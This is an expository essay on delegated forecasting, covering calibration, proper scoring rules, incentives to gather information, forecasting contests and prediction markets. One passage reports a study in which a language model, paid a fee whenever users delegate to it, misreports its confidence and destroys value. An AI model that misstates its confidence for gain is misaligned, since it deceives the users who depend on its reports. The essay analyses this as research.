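# Delegated Forecasting: When a Forecaster Gains by Withholding Information, and Whether Calibration Measures Can Make It Truthful

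## What it means for a forecaster to withhold information

Delegated forecasting is the practice of relying on someone else's probabilities. For example, an investor might ask an analyst how likely a share is to rise, or a hospital might use a program to estimate from scans how likely each tumour is to be malignant. The forecaster has information about an uncertain event and reports a probability for it. The principal rewards or judges the forecaster, usually because it has a decision to make and lacks the information to make it well. The principal sees the reported probabilities and, later, what happened, but not what the forecaster knew, so a forecaster can often report less than it knows without anyone noticing.

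In each round of forecasting, the forecaster first receives a private signal, meaning any evidence the principal lacks. The truthful forecast is the probability of the event that this signal implies. The forecaster then reports a number, which may differ from the truthful forecast. The principal, as the user of the forecast, chooses an action based on the report, and then the outcome occurs. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) models this sequence repeated over many periods. The user in the model initially knows nothing about the process that generates the events. It checks the forecaster's record and, if the record passes, accepts the next forecast as stated.

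### Four forecasters and one user

Jain and Perchet illustrate their model with a rain example, adapted here. The chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half, and the forecaster knows which kind of day it is. In their version, each day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 80%, and the forecaster's advantage is knowing this rule. The base rate, the overall frequency of rain, is 50%.

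For example, the user may have to decide whether to put up a marquee over an outdoor market. The marquee brings a gain of 2 if it rains and a loss of 3 if it stays dry. If the probability of rain is p, the expected gain is 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, so the marquee is worth putting up only if the chance of rain is at least 60%.

Suppose four forecasters all know the same thing but report it differently. The truthful forecaster says 80% on 80% days and 20% on 20% days. The flat forecaster says 50% every day. On an 80% day, the coarse forecaster says 60% two times in three and 40% otherwise, and on a 20% day it does the reverse. The extreme forecaster says 100% on every 80% day and 0% on every 20% day.

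### Calibration

The usual check on such forecasters goes back to the statistician A. P. Dawid, whose *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days to which the forecaster gives a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability it uses. This criterion is appealing because the user can apply it with only a list of reports and outcomes. As Guo, Li and Mu (2026) note in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, the user needs no theory of the weather and no knowledge of the forecaster's sources.

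The truthful forecaster is calibrated by construction, and the flat forecaster is calibrated because it rains on half of all days. The coarse forecaster is also calibrated. Of the days when it says 60%, two thirds are 80% days and one third are 20% days, so it rains on ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60% of them. The weights are swapped for the days when it says 40%, so it rains on 40% of those. The extreme forecaster is the only one that isn't calibrated, because it rains on 80% of the days when it says 100% and on 20% of the days when it says 0%.

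Jain and Perchet show the same pattern over ten days. It rains on four of the five days when the truthful forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain, and on three of the five days when the coarse forecaster predicts 60%. Both pass a test that allows for a little luck, but the extreme forecaster fails it.

The most common way to turn this check into a number is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, credit to a 1997 paper by Foster and Vohra. It is the average gap between each reported probability and the frequency that goes with it:

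$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{p} \frac{n_p}{T}\,\lvert p - r_p \rvert$$

Here T is the total number of forecasts, n_p is the number of times the forecaster reported p, and r_p is the fraction of those times that the event happened. Over a long record, the truthful, flat and coarse forecasters all have an ECE of zero, and the extreme forecaster has an ECE of 0.2. Over a short record, the observed frequencies vary by chance, so even the truthful forecaster shows some error.

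Truthfulness leads to calibration. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who updates them as outcomes come in, must be certain that it will turn out calibrated. But a calibrated forecaster need not be truthful. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that frequency.

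### Every calibrated forecast is somebody's truthful forecast

The flat forecaster is an extreme case of a general pattern. A forecast is calibrated exactly when it is the forecast a truthful person would give with some set of information, possibly much poorer than the forecaster's. Satopää (2017) states this equivalence in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, and Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) restate it for outcomes of any kind in *Hierarchies of Calibration*.

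Let X be the report and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 if it rains and 0 if not. The report is calibrated if the chance of rain, given only that the report was X, equals X. A calibrated X is therefore what an honest person would say if they knew the report and nothing else. Conversely, suppose X is the truthful forecast of someone with information G. Whenever that person says 60%, the chance of rain given G is 60%, so the frequency of rain across those occasions is also 60%, and the forecast is calibrated.

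In the rain example, suppose an honest forecaster has only a crude barometer, which points to "wet" on two thirds of the 80% days and on one third of the 20% days. This person's forecasts are 60% and 40%. The coarse forecaster knows far more but produces the same record. The flat forecaster produces the record of an honest person with no instrument. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes such a forecast, which ignores all case-by-case information, as ideal relative to the trivial information set. The extreme forecaster's record matches no honest person's, because anyone justified in saying 100% would be right every time.

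So a forecaster can withhold information and still be calibrated, and a good record can't settle whether they are holding back. Satopää remarks that forecasters may fail to use all they know because they can't reconcile it or because they conceal some of it. For someone who sees only the predictions, Satopää adds, the difference doesn't matter, and the unused information "may as well not exist". That is reasonable when the purpose is to combine predictions, as Satopää's is, but a principal who pays for the forecasts has more reason to care why information went unused.

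To apply a stricter test, the principal needs something besides the forecasts and outcomes, because Resin and colleagues call this form of calibration the strongest that one can state in terms of those two alone. Dawid's theorem covers a broader check, in which someone picks any set of days using facts available beforehand and compares the average forecast on those days with the frequency of rain. Applied to the 80% days, this check would expose the coarse forecaster, whose average report is about 53% even though it rains on 80% of them. But to pick out those days, the principal would need the forecaster's signal or a public fact closely tied to it.

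### More informative and less informative forecasts

The truthful forecaster and the flat one may be equally well calibrated, but the truthful one is more useful. The standard way to make this precise comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who in the early 1950s worked out when one experiment is better than another for every purpose. DeGroot and Fienberg applied the idea to forecasters. Forecaster A is at least as informative as forecaster B (their word is "refined") if someone who hears only A's forecasts could imitate B's using a randomising device. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) describes this as passing A's prediction through a noisy channel. The imitation only has to behave like B statistically, so it needn't match B day by day.

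Anyone who hears the truthful forecaster can imitate the coarse one by rolling a die. When the forecast is 80%, they say 40% if the die shows a five or a six, and 60% otherwise. When it is 20%, they say 60% on a five or a six, and 40% otherwise. Anyone who hears the coarse forecaster can imitate the flat one by ignoring the forecast. These steps can't be reversed, because rolling a die can't reveal which of the 60% days were really 20% days.

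If forecasters A and B are both calibrated and A is at least as informative as B, every user does at least as well with A's forecasts as with B's, whatever the decision. The table shows the average daily gain of three users who take the forecasts at face value. One should act when the chance of rain is at least 50% (gaining 1 if it rains and losing 1 if it doesn't), one is the user with the marquee, and one should act only when the chance is at least 90% (gaining 1 if it rains and losing 9 if it doesn't).

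| Forecaster | Reports | ECE | User who needs 50% | User who needs 60% | User who needs 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80%, 20% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coarse | 60%, 40% | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extreme | 100%, 0% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Coarse forecasts are worth nothing to the user with the marquee. A report of 60% leaves the user exactly indifferent, so it loses the whole gain of 0.5 a day, even though every forecast it receives is correct on average.

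The extreme forecaster serves two of the users as well as a truthful one would, because it sorts the days just as finely and these users happen to take the right action anyway. But the cautious user, told that rain is certain, acts on days when they shouldn't and ends up worse off than with no forecast. So a miscalibrated forecast can be better than a calibrated one for some users and worse for others. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) constructs a slightly miscalibrated rain forecaster that serves every user at least as well as a calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. The miscalibrated forecaster correctly says 0% or 100% on 99% of days, and errs only on the few days when it says 49% or 51%.

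A second description of the same ordering uses only the forecasts. The truthful forecasts are 80% on half the days and 20% on the other half. If the forecaster pools some days from each group and gives them all the pool's average chance of rain, the forecasts move closer together while their overall average stays at 50%. The result is a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful forecasts. The coarse forecasts of 40% and 60% are one example, and the flat forecasts are the extreme case, where every day gets 50%.

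Jain and Perchet assume that the long-run statistics of the process are stable. They prove that the forecasts of an informed and calibrated forecaster must then form a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful ones, and that the forecaster can achieve any such contraction that uses finitely many numbers. In the rain example, it may use any numbers from 20% to 80%, in any proportions that average 50%. A forecaster that wants the user to act can choose the numbers and proportions to make action more likely.

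Wider spread indicates more information only when forecasts are calibrated. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) shows that one calibrated forecast dominates another exactly when it is more spread out in this sense. An uncalibrated forecast may vary more just because it is erratic. The extreme forecaster has the widest spread of the four.

The ordering also does not rank every pair of forecasters. Suppose one calibrated forecaster says 80% on a quarter of days and 40% on the rest, while another says 70% and 30% equally often. A user who should act only when the chance exceeds 75% benefits only from the first forecaster, who sometimes says 80%. A user who should act whenever the chance exceeds 35% benefits only from the second, because only a report of 30% would change that user's decision. Two forecasters can therefore withhold different information without either withholding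 more than the other.

### Withholding and lying

The coarse forecaster shows that withholding information can be hard to separate from saying something false. On a third of the days when it knows the chance is 20%, it reports 60%. That report is untrue given what it knows that morning, but 60% is the correct frequency across all the days on which it reports 60%, so a user who takes the number at face value has the correct frequency in mind. The extreme forecaster's 100% is wrong even as a frequency across the days on which it reports 100%. A workable distinction is that a forecaster withholds information when it gives the same number to cases it can tell apart, and misleads when that number is wrong for those cases as a group.

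A user who watches the extreme forecaster for long enough can learn to read 100% as 80% and 0% as 20%, and so recover all the information the truthful forecaster would have given. Dawid mentions this as a common suggestion for poorly calibrated forecasters. Reinterpreting the coarse forecaster's probabilities does not help, because they are already calibrated.

A forecaster can also misstate the frequency and withhold information at once. One that says 90% every day is wrong about the frequency, and correcting it yields only the base rate. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) measured both kinds of loss in a similar setting. They told a language model its true chance of success on a task, let it report its confidence to a user, and gave it the objective of earning a fee whenever the user delegated the task to it. They attribute 71% of the value destroyed by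 its misreporting to information that the reports no longer carried. A user who understood how the model reported could have recovered only the rest.

### Where the incentive comes from

The most obvious reason a forecaster might withhold information is how it is paid. A flat fee gives it no incentive to share what it knows, whereas payment by a proper scoring rule does, because such a rule scores accuracy so that the expected score is best when the forecast is truthful. Competition can also be a reason. Information can lose its value once rivals have it, so a forecaster in a contest or market may prefer to save what it knows for its own later use. A forecaster may also have a stake in what the user does, like an analyst who earns a commission when a client buys. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) notes that an optimistic report from such a forecaster may reflect information,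 an attempt to influence the action, or both. Concern for reputation can instead make a forecaster too modest. Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent that expects to fail can keep the failure off its record by talking the user out of relying on it.

The remaining source is the measure the principal uses to judge the forecaster. Hartline and colleagues show that under ECE and the other calibration measures known before theirs, a forecaster who replaces all its reports with their average never raises its measured error on a finite record and often lowers it. In the rain example, a truthful forecaster who did this would give roughly the same reports as the flat one.

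## Why proper scoring rules reward full disclosure

A calibration check doesn't penalise a forecaster for lumping different cases together. A scoring rule scores each forecast using the reported probability and the outcome, and the principal can pay the forecaster based on the score. The rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the truthful one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

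The best-known example is squared error, which the meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. A forecaster who reports p loses (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry. If the truthful forecast is q, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster cannot affect the first term. The second is the squared gap between the report and the truthful forecast, so the forecaster does best by reporting q. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces it back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it is much harsher on confident errors. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then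 happens gets an infinitely bad score.

Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, so that a report of 80% receives a penalty of 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it doesn't. When the chance of rain is 80%, the truthful report has an expected penalty of 0.32, while a report of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.2. A principal who used this rule would therefore encourage the forecaster to exaggerate.

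### The shape that all proper rules share

McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 described all the proper scoring rules at once, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous and more general version. For a yes-or-no event, and with scores counted as rewards, every proper rule (leaving aside some technical exceptions) has the form

$$S(p,1) = G(p) + (1-p)\,G'(p), \qquad S(p,0) = G(p) - p\,G'(p)$$

where S(p, 1) is the reward for reporting p when the event happens, S(p, 0) is the reward when it doesn't, and G is a convex function with slope G′. A convex function is one whose graph never bends downwards. The rule is strictly proper if the graph also has no straight stretches.

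If the truthful forecast is q and the forecaster reports p, these formulas give an expected score of G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). This is the height at q of the tangent line to G at p. A convex function lies on or above all its tangent lines, so the forecaster can't expect more than G(q), which it gets by reporting q. Conversely, under any proper rule, the expected score from a fixed report is a straight line in q. A truthful forecaster's expected score is the maximum of these lines at each q, so it is a convex function of q.

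So G(q) is a truthful forecaster's expected score when its forecast is q. For the Brier score, G(q) = −q(1 − q). For the logarithmic score, G(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q).

The case against withholding follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least as high as the function of the average. Let Q be the forecast that follows from everything the forecaster knows, and let X be the forecast that follows from only part of it. Among the cases where the partial information gives the same X, the full forecast Q may vary, but it averages X. Jensen's inequality then gives

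$$E[G(Q) \mid X] \;\ge\; G(E[Q \mid X]) = G(X)$$

The left side is the average score from using all the information in those cases, and the right side is the score from using only part of it. Discarding information therefore never improves the expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, it worsens the expected score whenever the discarded information would have changed the forecast.

In the rain example, the truthful forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on both kinds of day. Saying 50% every day raises the expected loss to 0.25. The increase of 0.09 per forecast is the square of 0.3, the gap between 50% and the truthful forecast. Withholding therefore lowers the forecaster's expected pay, even if the principal never detects it.

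### Which part of the score withholding damages

The Brier score is the sum of a miscalibration term and a refinement term. If it rained on a fraction r of the days when a forecaster reported p, the average squared difference between p and the outcomes on those days is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). Averaging (p − r)² over all reports gives the miscalibration term. Averaging r(1 − r), the variance of the outcomes, gives the refinement term, which is small if the forecaster's reports separate wet days from dry ones.

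Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, credit this split to Sanders, Murphy, and DeGroot and Fienberg. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that a similar split exists for every proper score, with a calibration part that is best when the forecaster is calibrated. Applied to the four forecasters, with natural logarithms in the last column, it gives these expected losses:

| Forecaster | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
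|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Coarse | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Extreme | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | infinite |

The coarse and flat forecasters do worse than the truthful one only on refinement, so they pass a calibration check. The extreme forecaster does worse only on calibration, and relabelling its reports as 80% and 20% removes all 0.04 of its extra loss. The Brier score measures more than calibration, since the truthful forecaster's loss stays at 0.16 however long the record grows.

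The extreme forecaster has a lower Brier loss than the coarse one but an infinite logarithmic loss. Truthful reporting is optimal under every proper score, but the penalty for other reports depends on the score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that if one calibrated forecaster is at least as informative as another in Blackwell's sense, every strictly proper score ranks it at least as high. If neither is more informative, or if one is miscalibrated, the ranking can depend on the score.

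Schervish showed, and Gneiting and Raftery restate, that a proper score for a yes-or-no event can be written as a weighted total of the losses of many users, each with a different threshold for acting. Information that helps every user therefore improves the score. The rule is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0% to 100% equally, while the logarithmic score puts much more weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%.

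The user with the marquee has a single threshold of 60%. If this user paid the forecaster a share of the user's gain, the payment would be proper, because a truthful forecast leads to the best decision. But it wouldn't be strictly proper, because on an 80% day the forecaster would earn the same by saying 61%. The forecaster would have no reason to reveal information that wouldn't change the decision. That may suit this user, but another user with a threshold of 70% would make a worse decision based on the 61% forecast.

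### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the forecaster wants the highest expected score, and DeGroot and Fienberg see "little reason" to believe that real forecasters do. One reason for doubt is that a forecaster may dislike risk, and a strictly proper rule can itself lead such a forecaster to withhold information. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example that carries over to the rain forecaster. Suppose the principal pays $100 minus 100 times the squared error. On an 80% day, a forecaster who reports truthfully earns $96 if it rains and $36 if it doesn't, which averages $84. Reporting 50% earns $75 whatever happens. A forecaster who dislikes risk enough prefers the certain $75, and one with a milder dislike of risk still reports something between 50% and 80%.

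A principal who knows how the forecaster feels about risk can adjust the payments so that the forecaster's satisfaction, rather than its income, follows a proper rule. A principal without that knowledge has far fewer options. Liu and Saona study forecasters with a standard form of risk aversion and look for fixed payments that stay proper however strong the aversion is. Except when the forecaster reports complete certainty, such payments can depend on the report only through which outcome it rates more likely. They can therefore separate 80% days from 20% days, but not from 60% days. The principal can also use the score as the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. A forecaster who maximises expected utility then wants only the highest chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk.

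The principal can also make a proper rule improper by processing the scores. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. If the underlying score is the Brier score, though, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

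The argument also assumes that the forecaster has no stake in the decision, since a large enough stake would outweigh the 0.09. It assumes that the forecaster has no rival, since a forecaster who wants to beat someone else isn't simply maximising its own score. Finally, it assumes that the forecaster already has its information.

### When information is costly

Suppose the rain forecaster can learn what kind of day it is only by running a model that costs $10 a day. Under the quadratic payment above, the forecaster expects to be paid $84 if it runs the model and $75 if it doesn't. The extra $9 doesn't cover the model's cost, so it forecasts 50% every day. This forecast is now truthful, because the forecaster knows nothing more. The rule still rewards truthful reporting, as a proper rule should, but the user gets the same useless forecast as before.

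In general, the most that a risk-neutral forecaster will spend on information is the average of G over the forecasts it might end up with, minus G at the base rate. By Jensen's inequality, this amount is never negative, but it can be very small. A principal with unlimited money could multiply every payment until the forecaster's expected gain covered the cost of the research, but one with a fixed budget has to choose the rule more carefully.

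In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) asked which proper rule gives the largest reward for becoming informed when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. Their forecaster either makes an effort and receives a signal, or makes none and knows only the base rate. The best G is V-shaped and, in the symmetric case, has its lowest point at the base rate. In the rain example, this means paying $100 if the forecast falls on the side of 50% that matches the outcome, and nothing otherwise. An uninformed forecaster expects $50 and an informed one $80, so the model is worth running at any cost up to $30. Under the quadratic rule, it is worth running only at a cost up to $9, even though that rule pays the informed forecaster more on average.

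The V shape is best because it maximizes the reward for information, which is the average height of G at 20% and 80% minus its height at 50%. If we keep the heights of any convex G at 0%, 50% and 100% and join these points with straight lines, the lines lie on or above the original curve. The heights at 20% and 80% therefore rise or stay the same, while the height at 50% doesn't change. The payments also remain within the limits. When the base rate isn't 50%, the kink moves to the base rate and the sizes of the payments change, but the principal needs to know nothing else about the forecaster's information. Liu and Saona show that a version of this result also holds for risk-averse forecasters.

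However, the V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper. Its sides are straight, so a forecaster who knows the chance is 80% earns the same by saying 51%. It could also give the same forecast on 60% days and 90% days without earning less. So although this rule pays the most for gathering information, it gives the forecaster no reason to report all of it. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule makes the whole rule strictly proper, but the added incentive can be weak. With one part quadratic to nine parts V-shaped, the forecaster would spend up to $27.90 on the model, but saying 60% on an 80% day would cost it only 40 cents, which even a slight stake in the user's decision could outweigh.

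The quadratic rule does especially badly when the available information is weak. If the model could only separate 55% days from 45% days, the V-shaped rule would pay $5 for running it, while the quadratic rule would pay 25 cents. Li and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two rewards has no upper limit. They also give a reason to keep the quadratic rule when the principal doesn't know the base rate and so can't place the kink. No rule chosen without that knowledge has a worst-case reward for effort more than 32 times the quadratic rule's. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) identifies settings in which the quadratic or the logarithmic rule is the best choice.

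### When the forecaster chooses how much to learn

The V-shaped rule suits a forecaster with one decision to make about effort. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg consider a forecaster who can repeatedly run a costly weather simulation, and find that proper rules differ in how strongly they encourage further runs. Under the V-shaped rule, a forecaster who has reached 80% gains nothing from another run unless the result could push the forecast below 50%. A rule that curves everywhere always increases the expected reward for a sharper forecast. The best rule also depends on how evidence arrives. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023), where the forecaster gathers evidence over time, a V-shaped rule produces the most effort if any discovery settles the question. If the forecaster can receive only one kind of signal, the best rule may have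 another shape.

For a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, the best payment rule can be even simpler. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2026) studies a forecaster who chooses how precise a measurement to buy and then reports a single figure. The principal wants the most precise measurement that a fixed budget can secure. For many common error distributions, including the normal, the principal should pay the whole budget if the report falls within a set distance of the truth and nothing otherwise. This kind of rule is best however the cost rises with precision, but the right distance depends on that cost.

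When a forecaster covers many events, averaging the scores can also weaken the reward for effort. Suppose it forecasts rain in ten towns, each with a base rate of 50%, and a day's work has an independent 10% chance of revealing each town's outcome. If the principal averages ten V-shaped payments with a maximum of $100, the work raises expected pay by $5. If the forecaster may instead choose which town counts, the work raises expected pay by about $33, because there is a 65% chance of learning at least one outcome. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of rule for students who grade one another's work, to make them read carefully. It is less suitable for a principal who needs all ten forecasts, since nine of them no longer affect the forecaster's pay. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) considers forecasters who can work on some tasks and neglect others, and includes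 rules that pay only if enough of the predictions are right.

All these results depend on what the principal wants and what limits it faces. In Osband's *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989), the principal instead wanted to minimise the combined cost of forecasting errors and the forecaster's pay. The forecaster could buy precision at a constant price per unit, and the principal could verify neither the price nor the precision. The best contract was then a form of squared error. Osband also found that when the principal didn't know a forecaster's ability, making several forecasters compete tended to be worth much more than letting a forecaster reveal its ability through its choice of contract.

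## Rivals, markets and delayed rewards

Osband found that competition can be worth more to a principal than a choice of contracts, but this does not settle what the competitors are competing for. A contestant in a tournament wants to finish first, a trader may be able to sell the same information at a better price later, and most people prefer to be rewarded sooner. Each of these motives may lead a forecaster to report something false or incomplete even though the score is strictly proper.

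### A prize for the best score

Most forecasting contests add up each contestant's scores and give the prize to the highest total. Suppose two forecasters each predict the chance of rain on a single day, and the one with the lower Brier loss wins. The first knows that the chance is 80% and expects the second to say 90%. If the first says 80%, it wins only if the day stays dry, a 20% chance. If it says 91%, it wins if it rains, an 80% chance. The false report adds only 0.0121 to its expected Brier loss and quadruples its chance of winning the prize.

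Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. With more rivals, an honest forecaster can be left with no way to win. If the chance of rain is 50%, a forecaster who says so cannot beat rivals who say 40% and 60%, because one of them will be closer whether or not it rains. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, give a similar example in which the best forecaster can win only by reporting forecasts outside the range of the other two.

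Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. The gain from such tactics can be moderate. In a simulation in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), a perfect predictor in a pool of 30 players finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when it was truthful and 17.3% when it distorted two of its forecasts.

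*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that forecasters can still gain by misreporting when a contest has many questions. Many people assume otherwise because luck matters less in a longer contest. But a forecaster that is far ahead has a reason to hedge, meaning to report something closer to what its rivals say. Hedging lowers its expected score but also makes the score less variable, which protects its lead.

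In the rain example, suppose the informed forecaster competes for 30 days against one uninformed rival who says 50% every day. A day counts as "expected" if it rains on an 80% day or stays dry on a 20% day. The table shows how many expected days the informed forecaster needs to win, and its chance of getting that many.

| Report on 80% and 20% days | Expected days needed | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
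| 100%, 0% | 23 | 76.1% |
| 80%, 20% (truthful) | 20 | 97.4% |
| 65%, 35% | 18 | 99.7% |
| 51%, 49% | 16 | 99.98% |

The best strategy against this rival is to stay barely on the right side of 50%, which withholds nearly all the information about how likely rain is. Monroe and colleagues prove a more general result for an informed forecaster facing rivals who know only the base rate. If everyone else is roughly truthful, the informed forecaster does better by moving its reports halfway towards 50% than by staying close to the truth. For example, if it knows whether each event has a 90% or a 10% chance, and there are at least 32 events, reporting 70% and 30% beats any set of reports that stays within about 4 points of the truth on average. So the contest has no equilibrium in which everyone is nearly truthful, however many events there are.

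The gain from hedging becomes tiny in a long contest. Over 300 days, the truthful forecaster in the table would lose less than once in ten million contests. But a forecaster who hedges is just as unlikely to lose, so the prize gives the leader no appreciable reason to go back to forecasting truthfully either.

Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two contestants both report nearly truthfully. Each must be quite uncertain about how the scores will compare, and must put their own chance of winning at very roughly 20% to 80%. The probabilities of the possible score differences must also vary smoothly. A contestant's chance of winning then rises almost in a straight line with their score on any one event, so they do best by maximising that score. Adding events helps at first, but if the two forecasters differ in skill, the contest eventually stops being close. Monroe and colleagues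 expect exaggeration to persist among larger groups of good forecasters, since each must beat the luckiest of the others. They suggest that organisers reveal less on the leaderboard, so that contestants don't know whether they are far ahead or behind.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

A more thorough repair is to make the prize partly random. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest without randomness can be strictly truthful. Such a contest has only finitely many ways to pick a winner, whereas a contestant can report infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do as well as the truth. Their alternative, the event-lotteries mechanism, works as follows for a single event:

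1. The organiser scores each contestant with a strictly proper rule whose scores lie between 0 and 1, such as one minus the squared error.
2. Each of the n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize.
3. The organiser raises or lowers this chance by 1/n times the difference between the contestant's score and the average score of the others.
4. The organiser draws the winner at random, using these chances.

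If R_i is contestant i's score, its chance of winning is

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j\right)$$

The contestants' chances of winning always add up to one. A contestant cannot change its rivals' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its own expected score, which it does by reporting what it believes. On the 80% day, if the rival says 90%, the truthful forecaster now has a 50.5% chance of the prize. Saying 91% would reduce this to 49.9%.

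The drawback is that accuracy has little effect on who wins. With n contestants, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 contestants wins at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues show that, for one event and two contestants and under mild conditions, any contest that picks the more accurate forecaster more often than theirs must either reward misreporting or sometimes favour the less accurate forecaster.

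With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. The contest remains truthful as long as contestants believe the events are independent. But Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events required grows in proportion to the number of contestants. Even if one forecaster is perfect and the other 99 are hopeless, the perfect forecaster has only a 2% chance of winning each lottery, while each of the others has a chance just under 1%. In a short contest, one of the 99 is likely to finish ahead by luck.

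Frongillo and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting near-truthfulness. In one version of their contest, each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to e^(ηR), where R is its total score and η is a small constant chosen by the organiser. Changing one forecast then alters the chance of winning only slightly, and almost in proportion to the change in score. Any report too far from a contestant's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do. The number of events needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of contestants, which is as good as an organiser could achieve if everyone were honest.

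### Trading on what others don't know

Some prediction markets use a market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the market price is the current probability of the event. Each trader can move the price and, once the outcome is known, receives the new price's score minus the old price's score. A trader who acts only once does best to move the price to their truthful forecast, since they can't change the old price's score. A trader who can trade again may prefer to save their information for later.

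Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, study a short market in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Bob trades truthfully because he has only one trade, and Alice does the same on her last trade. If Alice can read Bob's information from the price he sets, the final price reflects everything they both know. Their combined expected earnings are then fixed, so Alice earns most by leaving Bob as little as possible. Whether she does this by revealing her information in her first trade or by waiting depends on how her information relates to Bob's.

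Suppose the market pays $100 for each unit of reduction in squared error, and the base rate of rain is 50%. Alice and Bob each have an instrument that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent given the weather. If Alice trades first, she moves the price to 80% or 20% and earns $9 on average. Bob then moves it to about 94% or 6% if his instrument agrees with hers, and back to 50% if it doesn't, earning $4.24 on average. If Alice waited for Bob to trade first, he would earn the $9 and she would earn the $4.24, so she does better by trading at once. Chen and colleagues prove that when signals are independent given the outcome, as they are here, immediate truthful trading is the only equilibrium under the logarithmic score.

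Now suppose that Alice and Bob each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and the event is that the two results differ. Computer scientists call this relation XOR, for "exclusive or". Whatever Alice sees, the chance that Bob's result differs is still 50%, and the same is true for Bob. Neither has any reason to move the price from 50%, even though together they know the answer. If Alice announced her result, she would earn nothing, and Bob, now certain of the outcome, could move the price to 0% or 100% and earn $25.

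With slightly biased coins, the information can get into the price, but the first trader to reveal it still earns very little. If each coin lands heads 60% of the time, the chance that they differ is 48%. Alice's truthful forecast is 40% if she sees heads and 60% if she sees tails, so trading on it first earns her only 96 cents on average. Bob can then work out her coin from the price, and he earns $24 by moving the price to the correct answer. Alice prefers to leave the price alone until Bob has traded, because then she earns the $24 and he earns the 96 cents.

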